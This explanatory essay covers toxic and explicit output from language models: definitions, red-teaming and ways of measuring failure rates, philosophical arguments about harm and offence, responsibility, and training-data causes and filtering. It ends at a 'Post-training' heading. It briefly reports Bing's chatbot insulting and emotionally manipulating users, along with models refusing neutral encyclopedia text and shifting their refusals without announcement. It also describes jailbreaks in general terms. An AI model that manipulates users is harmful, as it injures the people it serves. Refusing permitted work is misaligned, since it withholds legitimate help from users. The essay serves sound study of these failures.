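# Toxic and explicit output from language models: why it is wrong, how red-teaming finds it, and how often it occurs

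## What toxic and explicit output is, and what "how often" can mean

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Most of what they write is harmless, but occasionally a reply is hateful, abusive or sexually graphic. Users sometimes ask for such replies, but they can also appear when nothing in the conversation called for them.

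A prompt is the text a person gives a model. In a chat, each message from the user or the model is a turn, and each reply from the model is an assistant turn. The model's next reply depends on all the turns before it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build these models. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever it predicts badly. This produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the first half of a sentence from a forum quarrel, it may well supply the rest of the quarrel. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on chosen examples, then rewards the outputs that people prefer and penalises those they don't, until the model follows instructions and declines some requests.

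The public usually uses a language model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines one or more models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful text on its way in or out. Because a filter can stop an abusive reply after the model has written it, the product's failure rate can differ from the model's.

### Toxic, explicit and disallowed

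Toxic output is model-written text that is hateful, abusive, harassing or demeaning. Explicit output is text that describes sexual acts graphically, whether or not a rule forbids it. Disallowed content is output that breaks the developer's written rules.

Toxic and explicit output only partly overlap. If a novelist asks for a sex scene between two adults who love each other, and the model writes it in full physical detail, the scene is explicit but not toxic, because it demeans nobody. A courteous answer to a question about immigration is toxic if it argues that one ethnic group is by nature less intelligent than the rest, even though it contains no rude words or sexual content. A graphic sexual taunt aimed at the user would be both toxic and explicit.

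Swearing is not necessarily toxic or explicit. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* described a casual chat about an anime series in which ChatGPT used a strong swear word to stress how badly a character had behaved. The user had not used the word first. Some users would rather not read that from an assistant, but ChatGPT abused no one in the conversation.

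Published definitions draw these lines differently. IBM's *Toxic output risk for AI* (2024) counts hateful, abusive, profane and obscene content as toxic, along with bullying. By that definition, the swear word is toxic and the love scene might be too. Perspective API, an automated scorer of online comments that researchers have often used on model output, treats a comment as toxic when it is rude or unreasonable and would probably drive other people out of the conversation. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used that scorer in *RealToxicityPrompts* and warned that such detectors rely too heavily on swear words and slurs. They can score a harmless sentence as too toxic because it mentions a minority, and they may well miss politely worded racism. Human judges also disagree about toxicity, an issue that belongs with the grading of replies.

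*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, uses narrower categories. It defines hate as abusive, demeaning or violent content that targets protected classes, which are groups defined by traits such as race or religion. Harassment is abusive, hostile or threatening content aimed at anyone else. Toxic output includes both. The paper defines sexual content only as "disallowed sexual content", with a separate category for disallowed sexual content involving minors. The rate for the sexual content category therefore excludes explicit text that the rules permit, such as a graphic love scene.

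The rules also change over time. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. The first version, published in May 2024 with *Introducing the Model Spec*, had a flat rule against responding with "not safe for work" content. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 revision kept an absolute prohibition only for sexual content involving minors and treated erotica and gore as sensitive material that the model could produce in appropriate contexts. Separate rules covered hateful content and abuse. The novelist's chapter broke the rules in 2024, but the same text might have been acceptable a year later.

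Rules also differ between companies. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of behavioural principles, while OpenAI's Model Spec gives detailed guidelines. If two developers each publish a rate of disallowed content, a reader cannot tell from the two numbers alone which model writes worse text, because one developer may have stricter rules.

### Unprompted, requested and attacked for

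A failure is unprompted when the user did not ask for toxic or explicit output. IBM gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and emotionally manipulated users, according to a press article and screenshots that users posted.

But users often ask outright for an erotic story, a rude birthday poem about a friend, or a speech by a bigoted character in a play. Whether the model should write these is a matter of policy. The output can be toxic or explicit and still be what a user with a good reason needed. Refusing a legitimate request is also a fault, which developers call over-refusal.

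In an attack, the user expects the model to decline and tries to get the text anyway. Such an attempt is usually called a jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes jailbreaks as prompts "designed to circumvent safety guardrails". (A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards at release.) The attacker may disguise the request or build up to it over many turns.

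The distinction matters because it affects who is harmed. An unprompted insult reaches someone who did nothing to invite it. A successful attacker wanted the text, and any harm depends mostly on what the attacker then does with it. Some cases fall in between, such as a role-play that begins as mild flirtation and gradually moves to content the user never asked for.

Published rates do not always distinguish requested from unrequested toxicity. The one-line definition of harassment that Williams and colleagues give describes the content of the reply and does not mention the request, so on its face it covers both an insulting poem the user asked for and an insult the user did not ask for. The term "unprompted" can also mislead readers of older research. Gehman and colleagues use it for toxic text that a base model generates from only a start-of-text marker, in an experiment with no user who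 could have requested it.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail, to find its failures before others do. A 2023 US executive order on AI described it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (quoted in Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). The order included harmful or discriminatory outputs among those flaws.

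The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game that the Prussian army took up in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) instead links red to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy when the US military adopted the practice. Feffer and colleagues date the American usage to as early as the 1960s, when a red team played the Soviet side and a blue team the American one. In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe the security of classified computer systems, and the term spread to cybersecurity. Few people in AI knew it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, according to Majumdar and colleagues. Less than a year later DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what was then the biggest AI red-teaming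 exercise.

Red-teaming has spread quickly, but Feffer and colleagues found no consensus on its scope, its structure or how to judge its results when they surveyed the research literature and six exercises, most of them by AI companies. The team might be a handful of invited experts, a crowd of paid workers or conference visitors, or another language model. Feffer and colleagues also cite an older warning from computer security that red-teaming is not an audit. The warning is especially relevant to toxic output because a red team looks where it expects to find failures, so the share of its attempts that succeed depends on the team's skill and patience as well as on the model.

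### Four meanings of "how often"

Most confusion about failure rates comes from the denominator, and there are at least four possible ones. The same model's failure rate can be a hundred or more times higher on a test built from difficult cases than in ordinary use, and both figures can be correct.

One way to measure how often a model produces toxic text is to have it continue a fixed set of prompts. Gehman and colleagues built the best-known early set by taking about 100,000 sentences from web pages and cutting each in half. They had models complete each first half 25 times and reported, among other things, the share of prompts for which at least one completion scored as toxic. This share is much larger than the share of completions that are toxic. If each completion independently has probability *p* of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵, which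 is 53% when *p* is 3%. The results also depend on the prompts. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers from four bands of toxicity to get enough of them, which made their set far more toxic than an average web page.

Developers test chatbots on fixed sets of prompts too. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which some system cards call Production Benchmarks, consist of real conversations that earlier models handled badly. The test shows whether a new model handles these conversations better. OpenAI states that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

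To measure how often a model gives way to someone trying to break it, testers use a red-team exercise or a collection of jailbreaks. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that end in an output graded as a failure. This rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. One tester may count every message sent, while another may allow twenty tries at each forbidden request and record a success if any of them works, which raises the rate in the same way as counting the worst of 25 completions. Testers also try different requests and use different graders. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing rates that do not measure the same thing.

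Neither sort of test gives the rate per ordinary turn, the share of all replies in everyday use that are failures. After release, a developer can measure this by grading a random sample of assistant turns from real traffic, which gives the production rate. Before release, Williams and colleagues approximate it by picking random user turns from conversations with an earlier model, cutting each conversation off at that point, and having the new model write the next reply. They report results per 100,000 assistant turns because the failures are too rare for percentages to be convenient. Such a rate describes only the traffic it was sampled from. Their sample came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. The rate also describes the model without the filters around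 it, so OpenAI expects the rate in the finished product to be lower.

A parent or a regulator may care more about a fourth quantity, the chance that a given person who uses a chatbot for months will see at least one such reply. This depends on how failures are spread across users as well as on the rate per turn. Suppose there are 10 failures per 100,000 turns and each user receives 1,000 replies over half a year, which averages one failure for every ten users. If failures occur at random, about 9.5% of users will see at least one. If they are concentrated, with each affected user seeing twenty, only 0.5% of users will see any. Concentration seems likely, since people use chatbots for different things.

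To answer this question, a study would have to follow the same accounts over time and count people instead of replies. The method of Williams and colleagues cannot do that because it grades one reply per sampled conversation, and the researchers receive the conversations without account identifiers, so they can't tell which ones belong to the same person. Simulated long conversations come somewhat closer. OpenAI runs some in which a model plays the user and the graders check every reply, but the GPT-5.4 card describes them only for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Each simulation also covers only one conversation, and a person who uses a chatbot for months has hundreds.

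## Deciding which outputs are wrong, and why

Toxic or explicit output is not always wrong. A historian may need a model to translate a racist pamphlet, but the same words would be indefensible in reply to a child's homework question. Anyone who counts failures has to decide what makes an output wrong, and the count depends on that decision. An argument about hurt feelings applies to different replies than an argument about racial equality. Philosophers developed most of these arguments for human speakers, often to settle what a state may ban. A reason too weak to justify a legal ban may still be good enough for a model to decline, because a developer that limits its own model is not passing a criminal law.

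### Harm to the person addressed

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. Abuse can plausibly do that to its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* draws this argument mainly from *Words That Wound* (1993), a book of essays by Mari Matsuda, Charles Lawrence, Richard Delgado and others about "assaultive speech", or words used as weapons. Delgado stressed immediate emotional distress. Lawrence added that the shock leaves victims unable to answer back, and Matsuda noted that they may change how they live to avoid more abuse. Katharine Gelber and Luke McNamara interviewed targets of racist speech and found that the harms often lasted.

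Some of this injury depends on a human attacker. A stranger who shouts a slur in the street might become violent. A chatbot can't physically attack its user, who can close the chat, and usually nobody else sees the insult. But people confide in chatbots, and an insult that draws on what they have confided could hurt more than a stranger's. Aytekin (2025), in *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?*, argues that a slur keeps its historical and emotional charge when a machine produces it, so the reader's pain is just as real. Much of the evidence behind that claim concerns online abuse by people, so it doesn't show how much of the injury remains when the reader knows that no person wrote the words.

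The argument still gives developers a good reason to stop models from abusing their users. It applies less to a politely worded racist essay when the user asked for it, enjoys it and belongs to no targeted group.

### Harm to the group spoken about

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that members of every group are entitled to a public assurance that others will treat them as equals. He calls hate speech in public places "a sort of slow-acting poison" that weakens this assurance, even for people whom no one has insulted directly.

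Waldron's argument depends on publicity. A Muslim who sees a flyer telling Muslims to leave learns that some of her neighbours want her gone. A racist answer in a private chat reaches one user and is not evidence of what any neighbour thinks. The argument therefore applies only weakly to most chatbot replies, and more strongly when someone posts the reply publicly. It also applies if a popular chatbot becomes known for demeaning a group, because the group's members then learn that a large company tolerates this.

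Rae Langton and Mary Kate McGowan make a different argument, based on J. L. Austin's observation that speaking can itself be an action, as well as a cause of later effects. Someone who says "I promise" has made a promise, whatever happens next. Langton and McGowan argue that uttering hate speech can likewise be an act of ranking a group as inferior or licensing discrimination. McGowan compares it to a hotel's "Whites Only" sign, which is an act of discrimination regardless of its effect on the guests.

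The sign sets a rule because the hotel controls its rooms. If a passer-by scrawled the same words on a wall, they would be vile but would set no rule. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable authority over anyone. But if a landlord's chatbot tells applicants of one ethnicity that the flats are not for them, the landlord has discriminated, even if nobody at the firm chose the words. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate an act of speech from its effects as cleanly as this argument requires.

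Lawrence describes how racist speech can do harm in private. It makes listeners find members of the demeaned group less credible, so they reject ideas they would have accepted from a white speaker. A manager who mistakes a chatbot's polite racism for information might then give less weight to what a colleague from that group says. This is a reason to treat the courteous essay as a failure even when its only reader was pleased with it.

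### Offence

Much explicit output harms nobody, but people object to it because it disgusts or embarrasses them. In *Offense to Others* (1985), Feinberg held that preventing serious offence can be a good reason for a law even where no one suffers harm. He illustrated this with an imagined bus ride on which the other passengers do one revolting or embarrassing thing after another, and getting off would be inconvenient.

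Feinberg measured the seriousness of an offence by how intense the reaction is, how long it lasts and how widely people would share it. He discounted offence that people could easily have avoided, and gave no weight to complaints from anyone who had consented to the experience. The remaining offence had to outweigh the value of the offending conduct.

A love scene that a novelist requests is clearly acceptable, because the only reader asked for it. The same scene in the middle of a conversation about tax is an offence in Feinberg's sense. It is also harder to avoid than a lurid book, which a reader can leave closed, because the user has read the first sentence before she can decide not to. The strong swear word in the chat about an anime series barely counts as an offence, because the reaction is mild and brief, and many people would not have it.

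The weakness of the offence principle is that it counts people's reactions whether or not they are reasonable. In a society where most people find a love story between two men disgusting, the seriousness test alone would count against the story. Considering consent and avoidability as well removes most of this problem, because readers who dislike such stories don't have to request them. Offence is therefore a good guide for developers deciding what a model should write unprompted, but it is a poor reason to refuse an adult's request.

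### Scale and repetition

A rude person reaches a few people a day, but a service that sends a billion replies a day sends 100,000 failures if 10 in every 100,000 replies fail. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that models trained on web text repeat its prejudices and may amplify them. People then share the output, and later models train on it. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind put toxic language and discrimination in the first of six areas of risk in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). Aytekin adds deliberate misuse, since one malicious person with a model can produce more personalised insults than anyone could type.

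Each insulting reply is wrong on its own, and scale multiplies that wrong, whereas a stereotype may appear only across many replies. Suppose a model writes a million crime stories and nearly always gives the thief the same ethnicity. Each story may be innocent, since some thieves do belong to that group, but the pattern is wrong. A million human writers would have varied the thief's ethnicity more. A test that grades replies one at a time will miss this pattern, even if it grades each reply correctly.

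A chatbot's hateful reply can do harm even though the web already holds more hatred than anyone could read, because the reply goes straight to someone who asked a question and may well believe the answer. The usual objection, that a little more hatred makes no difference, is persuasive only for text that sits unread on a website.

### When no speaker means the words

Aytekin argues that a language model can produce insulting words but cannot insult anyone, because insulting someone means acting with the purpose of hurting them. In Aytekin's view, a model has no such intention, does not understand what a slur means and feels no contempt. The claim about feeling is the least secure. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, cites Eric Schwitzgebel's view that nobody, not even experts, knows whether AI systems are conscious.

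If Aytekin is right, one argument against slurs does not apply to machines. *No Harm, Still Foul* defends the intuition that a person who mutters a slur alone in a room does wrong, because expressing a morally defective attitude is objectionable in itself. A model with no attitudes cannot express one, so a toxic reply that nobody reads wrongs nobody. In red-teaming, the only reader is often a tester who was trying to provoke the reply, so the reply matters mainly as evidence of what the model might write to someone else.

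A more radical doubt is whether the words mean anything at all. Bender and colleagues suggested that readers who find meaning in machine text are under an illusion, because they can't help treating it as the message of someone accountable. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that words carry their public meaning whatever the speaker had in mind. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake has still said something false, even though she didn't intend to. Their main example is a conversation in which ChatGPT flattered a writer and invented quotations from her essays, but by the same reasoning, a sentence that calls an ethnic group stupid makes a demeaning claim about that group even if a model produced it.

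People can cause harm through speech without intending to. A dogwhistle is a phrase or image that seems innocent to most people but stirs up prejudice in some of them. During the 1988 US presidential campaign, supporters of George H. W. Bush attacked his opponent with an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed rape while on temporary release. The philosopher Jennifer Saul observes that television producers who kept replaying it spread the association between Blackness and crime, though they had no wish to stir up racial fear. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, analysing output from the hearer's perspective to avoid ascribing intent to the system.

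The arguments from injury, lost credibility, offence and scale still apply when the text has no speaker, because they all concern what happens to people. The argument from subordination then applies only if a person or company with authority stands behind the text, as the landlord does.

### Who answers for the output

If nobody can sensibly blame the model, three other parties could be to blame. The developer chooses the training data, post-training and filters. The deployer, which may be the same company, builds the model into a product and writes its standing instructions. The user types the request.

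Some philosophers say that the humans behind a chatbot speak through it, as a client speaks through a lawyer. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, disputes this for chatbots that keep learning from their users. If one wrongly tells you that the sun is shining, the company did not make that statement and could not have foreseen it, yet somebody seems to owe you an apology. Löhr still accepts that the company is responsible for racist or sexist output, as Microsoft was for its chatbot Tay, because it can fix the product. The legal scholar Peter Salib also denies that a model's output is its creator's speech, just as a child's speech is not her parents'. But a company can be answerable for what its product writes without having said it, much as manufacturers are answerable for faulty brakes.

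Who is responsible for a toxic output depends on what the user asked for and what they do with the text. The developer is primarily responsible for an unprompted insult, and the deployer shares the blame if its instructions called for a cruel persona. When someone uses a model to harass another person, Aytekin holds that user responsible. The developer may still be at fault if the abuse was easy to foresee and prevent. The philosopher Sarah Fisher, whose work Brown discusses, argues that users control too little of the wording to count as sole authors of what a model writes for them, but that someone who copies the text into a social media post has adopted it. Brown asks what counts as adopting it.

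The law has not settled who is responsible for a chatbot's words. In *Garcia*, a wrongful death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, the plaintiff blamed the company. The company's motion to dismiss implied that the user was responsible, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). Lyons (2026) recounts in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the court said it was not yet prepared to hold that a language model's output is speech, and that the case was settled. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that Character.AI's users also disagree about who is responsible. It adds that companies like Character.AI differ from social networks because their own systems create the risky text, whereas social networks host what their users write.

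### The case for leaving output alone

Freedom of expression protects audiences as well as speakers, so it still applies when there is no speaker. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the US Supreme Court acknowledged that refusing a visa to a Belgian Marxist limited the rights of Americans who wanted to hear him. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein infers that restricting speech people want to hear needs a justification, even if the speaker has no rights. Bassini's *Speech without a Speaker* takes a similar approach to European law, based on the right to receive information. Lyons concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected speech in the United States. The moral point is that an adult who wants erotica, a cruel joke or the best case for a repugnant view is deciding for herself what to read, and a company that refuses is treating her as unfit to decide.

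The legal rights mostly restrain governments, so nobody has a right to make a particular company write for them, just as no novelist can force a publisher to print a book. But a lawful refusal can still be condescending. When the text affects only the adult who asked for it, the freedom argument should usually prevail. It doesn't excuse an insult the user never wanted, or a message she wants to send to somebody else.

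Writers also have a claim to some offensive output, because a novel about segregation needs characters who talk like segregationists, and satire often works by speaking in the voice it mocks. Philosophers disagree about whether a slur offends even inside quotation marks. Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore hold that slurs are prohibited words and that the prohibition covers mentioning them as well as using them. Elisabeth Camp thinks that when someone reports what another person said, listeners can sometimes attribute the contempt to that person rather than to the one reporting it. Her view better explains how people read fiction, since they attribute a villain's hatred to the villain. The best reply is that someone can remove the fictional setting. Three pages of a villain's oratory with no plot and no other characters will work as a pamphlet once the villain's name is deleted. A fictional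 setting should therefore count in a text's favour to the extent that the text depends on it.

Teachers, content moderators, historians and the people hateful text attacks may all need to quote it. Gelber proposes that the state help targets of hate speech answer it with newsletters, broadcasts and workshops. A model that refuses to work with racist text can't help them draft those answers. Defenders of hate speech bans object that "more speech" is a poor remedy for people abuse has shocked or frightened into silence. That may be a good reason to protect people from abuse, but it doesn't justify refusing to help those who want to reply.

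The hardest objection to answer is that a few companies now set the limits of expression for everyone else. Brown cites a 2024 review by Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama, who found that AI companies' content policies restrict significantly more than international human rights standards would justify. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and every two weeks asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat it. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. These rates are low, and few people ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia, but models should hardly ever refuse neutral reference text as harmful. The refusals also changed without announcement. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material about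 medication abortion that September. The researchers suggest links to events at the time, but their only evidence is the timing.

One reply is that companies have freedom of expression too. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated social networks' moderation choices as expressive, and the same reasoning may apply to a developer's choice of what its model writes. A government that forced every chatbot to be permissive would also be controlling expression. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh answers the fear of a slippery slope by pointing out that defamation laws have not led to bans on fair criticism. He thinks the danger lies in vague wording and biased enforcement, which lawmakers can correct.

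That answer is weaker for companies, because users can't vote them out or appeal to a court. OpenAI says it publishes its rules because control of AI should not be concentrated in a few hands, and it has run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Publication and consultation help, but the company still decides. Independent monitoring and a choice of models would be better protection. The objection is also stronger against some rules than others. Making a model refuse one side of a political question suppresses opinion, so it needs a much stronger justification than stopping the model from insulting its users, which suppresses no one's opinion.

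### What developers' rules forbid

OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec has separate rules on hateful content and abuse, which match the harms to groups and to the person addressed described above. Under another rule, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, the model should transform restricted or sensitive material when asked, even if it would not write that material from scratch. This helps translators and researchers.

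The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids users to generate hate speech, harassment or insults, but allows for exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on lists of banned topics. It instructs Claude to weigh factors such as how severe a harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. Claude is also supposed to preserve users' basic dignity even if a deployer instructs it to demean them.

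Under all of these documents, a model should not produce racial abuse for its own sake. They leave different amounts to judgement, so they differ on borderline cases such as the villain's speech. National law adds further differences. Dai and colleagues note that China requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and they found that DeepSeek often refused topics that are sensitive in China, while OpenAI's models did not.

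A written rule is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta to state their policies on 45 categories of harm. A policy could be absolute, allow exceptions under stated conditions, or also vary with framing such as fiction. All four models gave the same type of rule in only 5 categories. Meta's Llama 3.3 gave rules of absolute refusal in 80% of categories, and GPT-4.1 in 20%. Llama's responses to harmful requests matched its stated rules only about a quarter of the time, compared with four-fifths for OpenAI's o4-mini in the categories where it gave a usable answer. The exact shares deserve some caution because DeepSeek's model, one of the four tested, also sorted the rules into types. The gaps are large enough that a user could not learn a model's limits by asking it.

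### Features that should weigh on a count

If graders record only whether each reply was toxic, an insult to a grieving user and a rude birthday poem count the same. Five features distinguish such cases, and graders can record most of them from the conversation.

Whether toxic output is wrong depends mostly on its target. Abuse of the user hurts someone who is certain to read it. Demeaning claims about an ethnic group can also harm people who never read them. Abuse of a private person named by the user can harm that person if the user shares it, while a fictional character can't be harmed. Criticism of a politician or a religion should be allowed more freely than contempt for the religion's followers, because a society has to be able to argue about politicians and religions.

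Many outputs that look like failures are acceptable because the user consented to them. A user who asks for a merciless critique of his haircut isn't wronged when he gets one. But he can't consent for anyone else, so a request to humiliate a classmate is still a request to harm her. Consent can also end partway through a role-play, and a grader who sees only the last message can't tell what the user accepted.

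The argument that adults should be free to request explicit text does not extend to a child who asks for it, and sexual content about minors is wrong whoever requests it. The rules on both need separate treatment. Since a model often has to guess a user's age, a test should record what the conversation revealed about it, as well as the true age if the tester knows it.

Context includes the purpose of the request, the surrounding text and the product. A slur in a translated court transcript differs from the same slur in a greeting. An explicit scene may be what the deployer promised on a fiction site for adults, but it would be a serious failure in a homework helper. Testers who give a model bare prompts remove much of this context, so graders have to guess at it.

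Reach is the hardest feature to observe, because a developer seldom knows where a reply goes after the user copies it. The request gives some clues. For example, someone who asks for fifty versions of an ethnic insult, each short enough for a social media post, probably plans to post them. Reach also depends on how widely the model is used and how easily the fault is triggered. A fault that a common question triggers in a popular product will affect more people than a worse fault that takes an expert an afternoon to provoke.

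## Knowing where such output comes from

How easily a prompt triggers toxic or explicit output depends on what caused the fault. If a model learned to imitate forum quarrels, an angry message may lead it to reply with hostility. If a company has given its chatbot a bad instruction, ordinary users may see such output until someone removes the instruction. Testers who know the possible causes can work out which conditions to vary.

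### Toxic text in the training data

Much pre-training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or from cleaned-up selections of it. Gehman and colleagues examined two smaller collections, each with about eight million documents that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on one, and the other is an open replica. Perspective API scored 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's collection as toxic, and 2.1% in the replica. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had also appeared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit quarantined, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit banned. OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive forums, but many toxic documents still got through.

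In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label three million web pages, a third from Common Crawl and the rest from two cleaned datasets, C4 and FineWeb. They counted a page as toxic if it promoted hatred, misinformation, crime or self-harm, or if it was sexually explicit or exploitative. By that broad definition, 4.1% of Common Crawl pages were toxic, compared with 3.9% in FineWeb and 2.1% in C4. Sexual pages made up 2.2% of Common Crawl, and pages promoting hate or violence made up 0.2%.

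An earlier audit by Luccioni and Viviano, cited in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), also found explicit material on about 2% of Common Crawl pages. But it found hate speech on 2–6%, at least ten times the share that Mendu and colleagues found. Luccioni and Viviano relied on keywords, while Mendu and colleagues put neutral reports about hatred in a separate category. GPT-4o also missed about two-fifths of the hateful pages in a set that experts had labelled by hand. The figure for explicit pages therefore looks fairly reliable, while the figure for hateful pages depends heavily on the definition.

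Respectable sources contain such text too. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye and colleagues found that 18% of the samples in a collection of books scored as toxic, compared with less than 1% for Wikipedia. This is not surprising, since many novels contain quarrels and sex. The problem extends beyond English. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues found widespread but uneven pollution in 11 open Chinese datasets, and the polluted web content changed between 2021 and 2026.

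Pre-training on this text teaches the model to produce text like it. Whenever the next word in a quarrel is an insult, training adjusts the model so that insults become more likely in similar quarrels. As Welbl and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a model that learns to predict toxic documents will "by design of the objective" learn some of the structure of toxic language.

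Experiments give strong evidence that training text is a cause, because changing what a model learns from its text changes how toxic its output is. Gehman and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 further on either non-toxic or toxic documents, then had each copy write 25 passages without a prompt. The chance that at least one passage would be toxic fell from 33% to 9% after the non-toxic documents and rose to 93% after the toxic ones. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues removed one kind of source at a time before training. Leaving out books made the model's output less toxic, and leaving out Wikipedia made it more so. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that reduces the influence of the training passages most responsible for toxic output. In small models, the method cut the probability of toxic output by a factor of roughly four to eight.

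### Filtering the data

Developers can remove such text before training, and *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes three ways. They can block web addresses, which works well against pornography but misses abuse on ordinary sites. They can delete documents that contain forbidden words, which catches more but also removes an essay about the history of a slur. Or they can score each document with a program called a classifier, though they have often used commercial classifiers that nobody outside the vendor can inspect.

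Outsiders rarely know how a developer filtered its training data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. Few developers had released enough to let anyone repeat their filtering, and the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention a filtering method. Testers therefore usually have to assume that a model's training data included some of every kind of text.

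Filters also remove text that isn't toxic. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied a widely used list of sexual terms to Common Crawl and found that it removed 4.2% of sentences that mention Western women, against 2.3% for Western men. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked at sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The same word list had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged, but this figure needs some caution because it comes from two students who judged 500 sentences, and the researchers had deliberately included many on which the systems gave different results. Nearly 3,000 other sentences passed all four filters even though a separate moderation model had marked them as toxic or demeaning.

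Filtering out toxic text can also make a model worse at some tasks. Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on versions of C4 with documents above various levels of toxicity removed. The more they removed, the less toxic the models' output became, but the worse the models were at recognising toxicity. Removing about a quarter of the documents lowered scores on unrelated questions by 2% on average, perhaps only because less text was left. The models best at recognising toxicity were trained on C4 with the least toxic documents removed instead.

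Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether some toxic training text might even help. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean text plus enough text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each version less toxic. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good replies, while preference training uses pairs of replies and teaches the model to favour the better one. Steering pushes the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes, without changing the model itself. The table gives average toxicity, from 0 to 100, when the models continued passages from ToxiGen, a test set about 13 demographic groups.

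| Version | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| With weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The 4chan text made the base model more toxic, but every correction then worked better. Above about 10% 4chan text, the benefit shrank. Li and colleagues think that a model which has seen little toxic text represents toxicity in the same internal directions as unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those concepts. With more examples, they think, the model represents toxicity more separately. In support, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the 25% version than from that of the clean one.

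The result is a good reason not to assume that the least toxic training data produces the least toxic chatbot, but it doesn't establish how much toxic text developers should include. The models were tiny by current standards, the toxic text came from one extreme forum, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right proportion by experiment.

Filtering training data works much better against knowledge than against toxicity. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text, and their largest model learned medicine as slowly as if it had been trained with 7,000 times less computing power. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports lasting effects from filtering out text related to biological threats, but not from filtering out toxic text. The proposed explanation is that toxicity is a tendency that needs no precise knowledge. A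 model can put together an insult from ordinary words, but it cannot easily reconstruct a laboratory procedure it has never read. A model therefore still needs testing for toxic output, even if its developer filtered the training data carefully.

### Post-training

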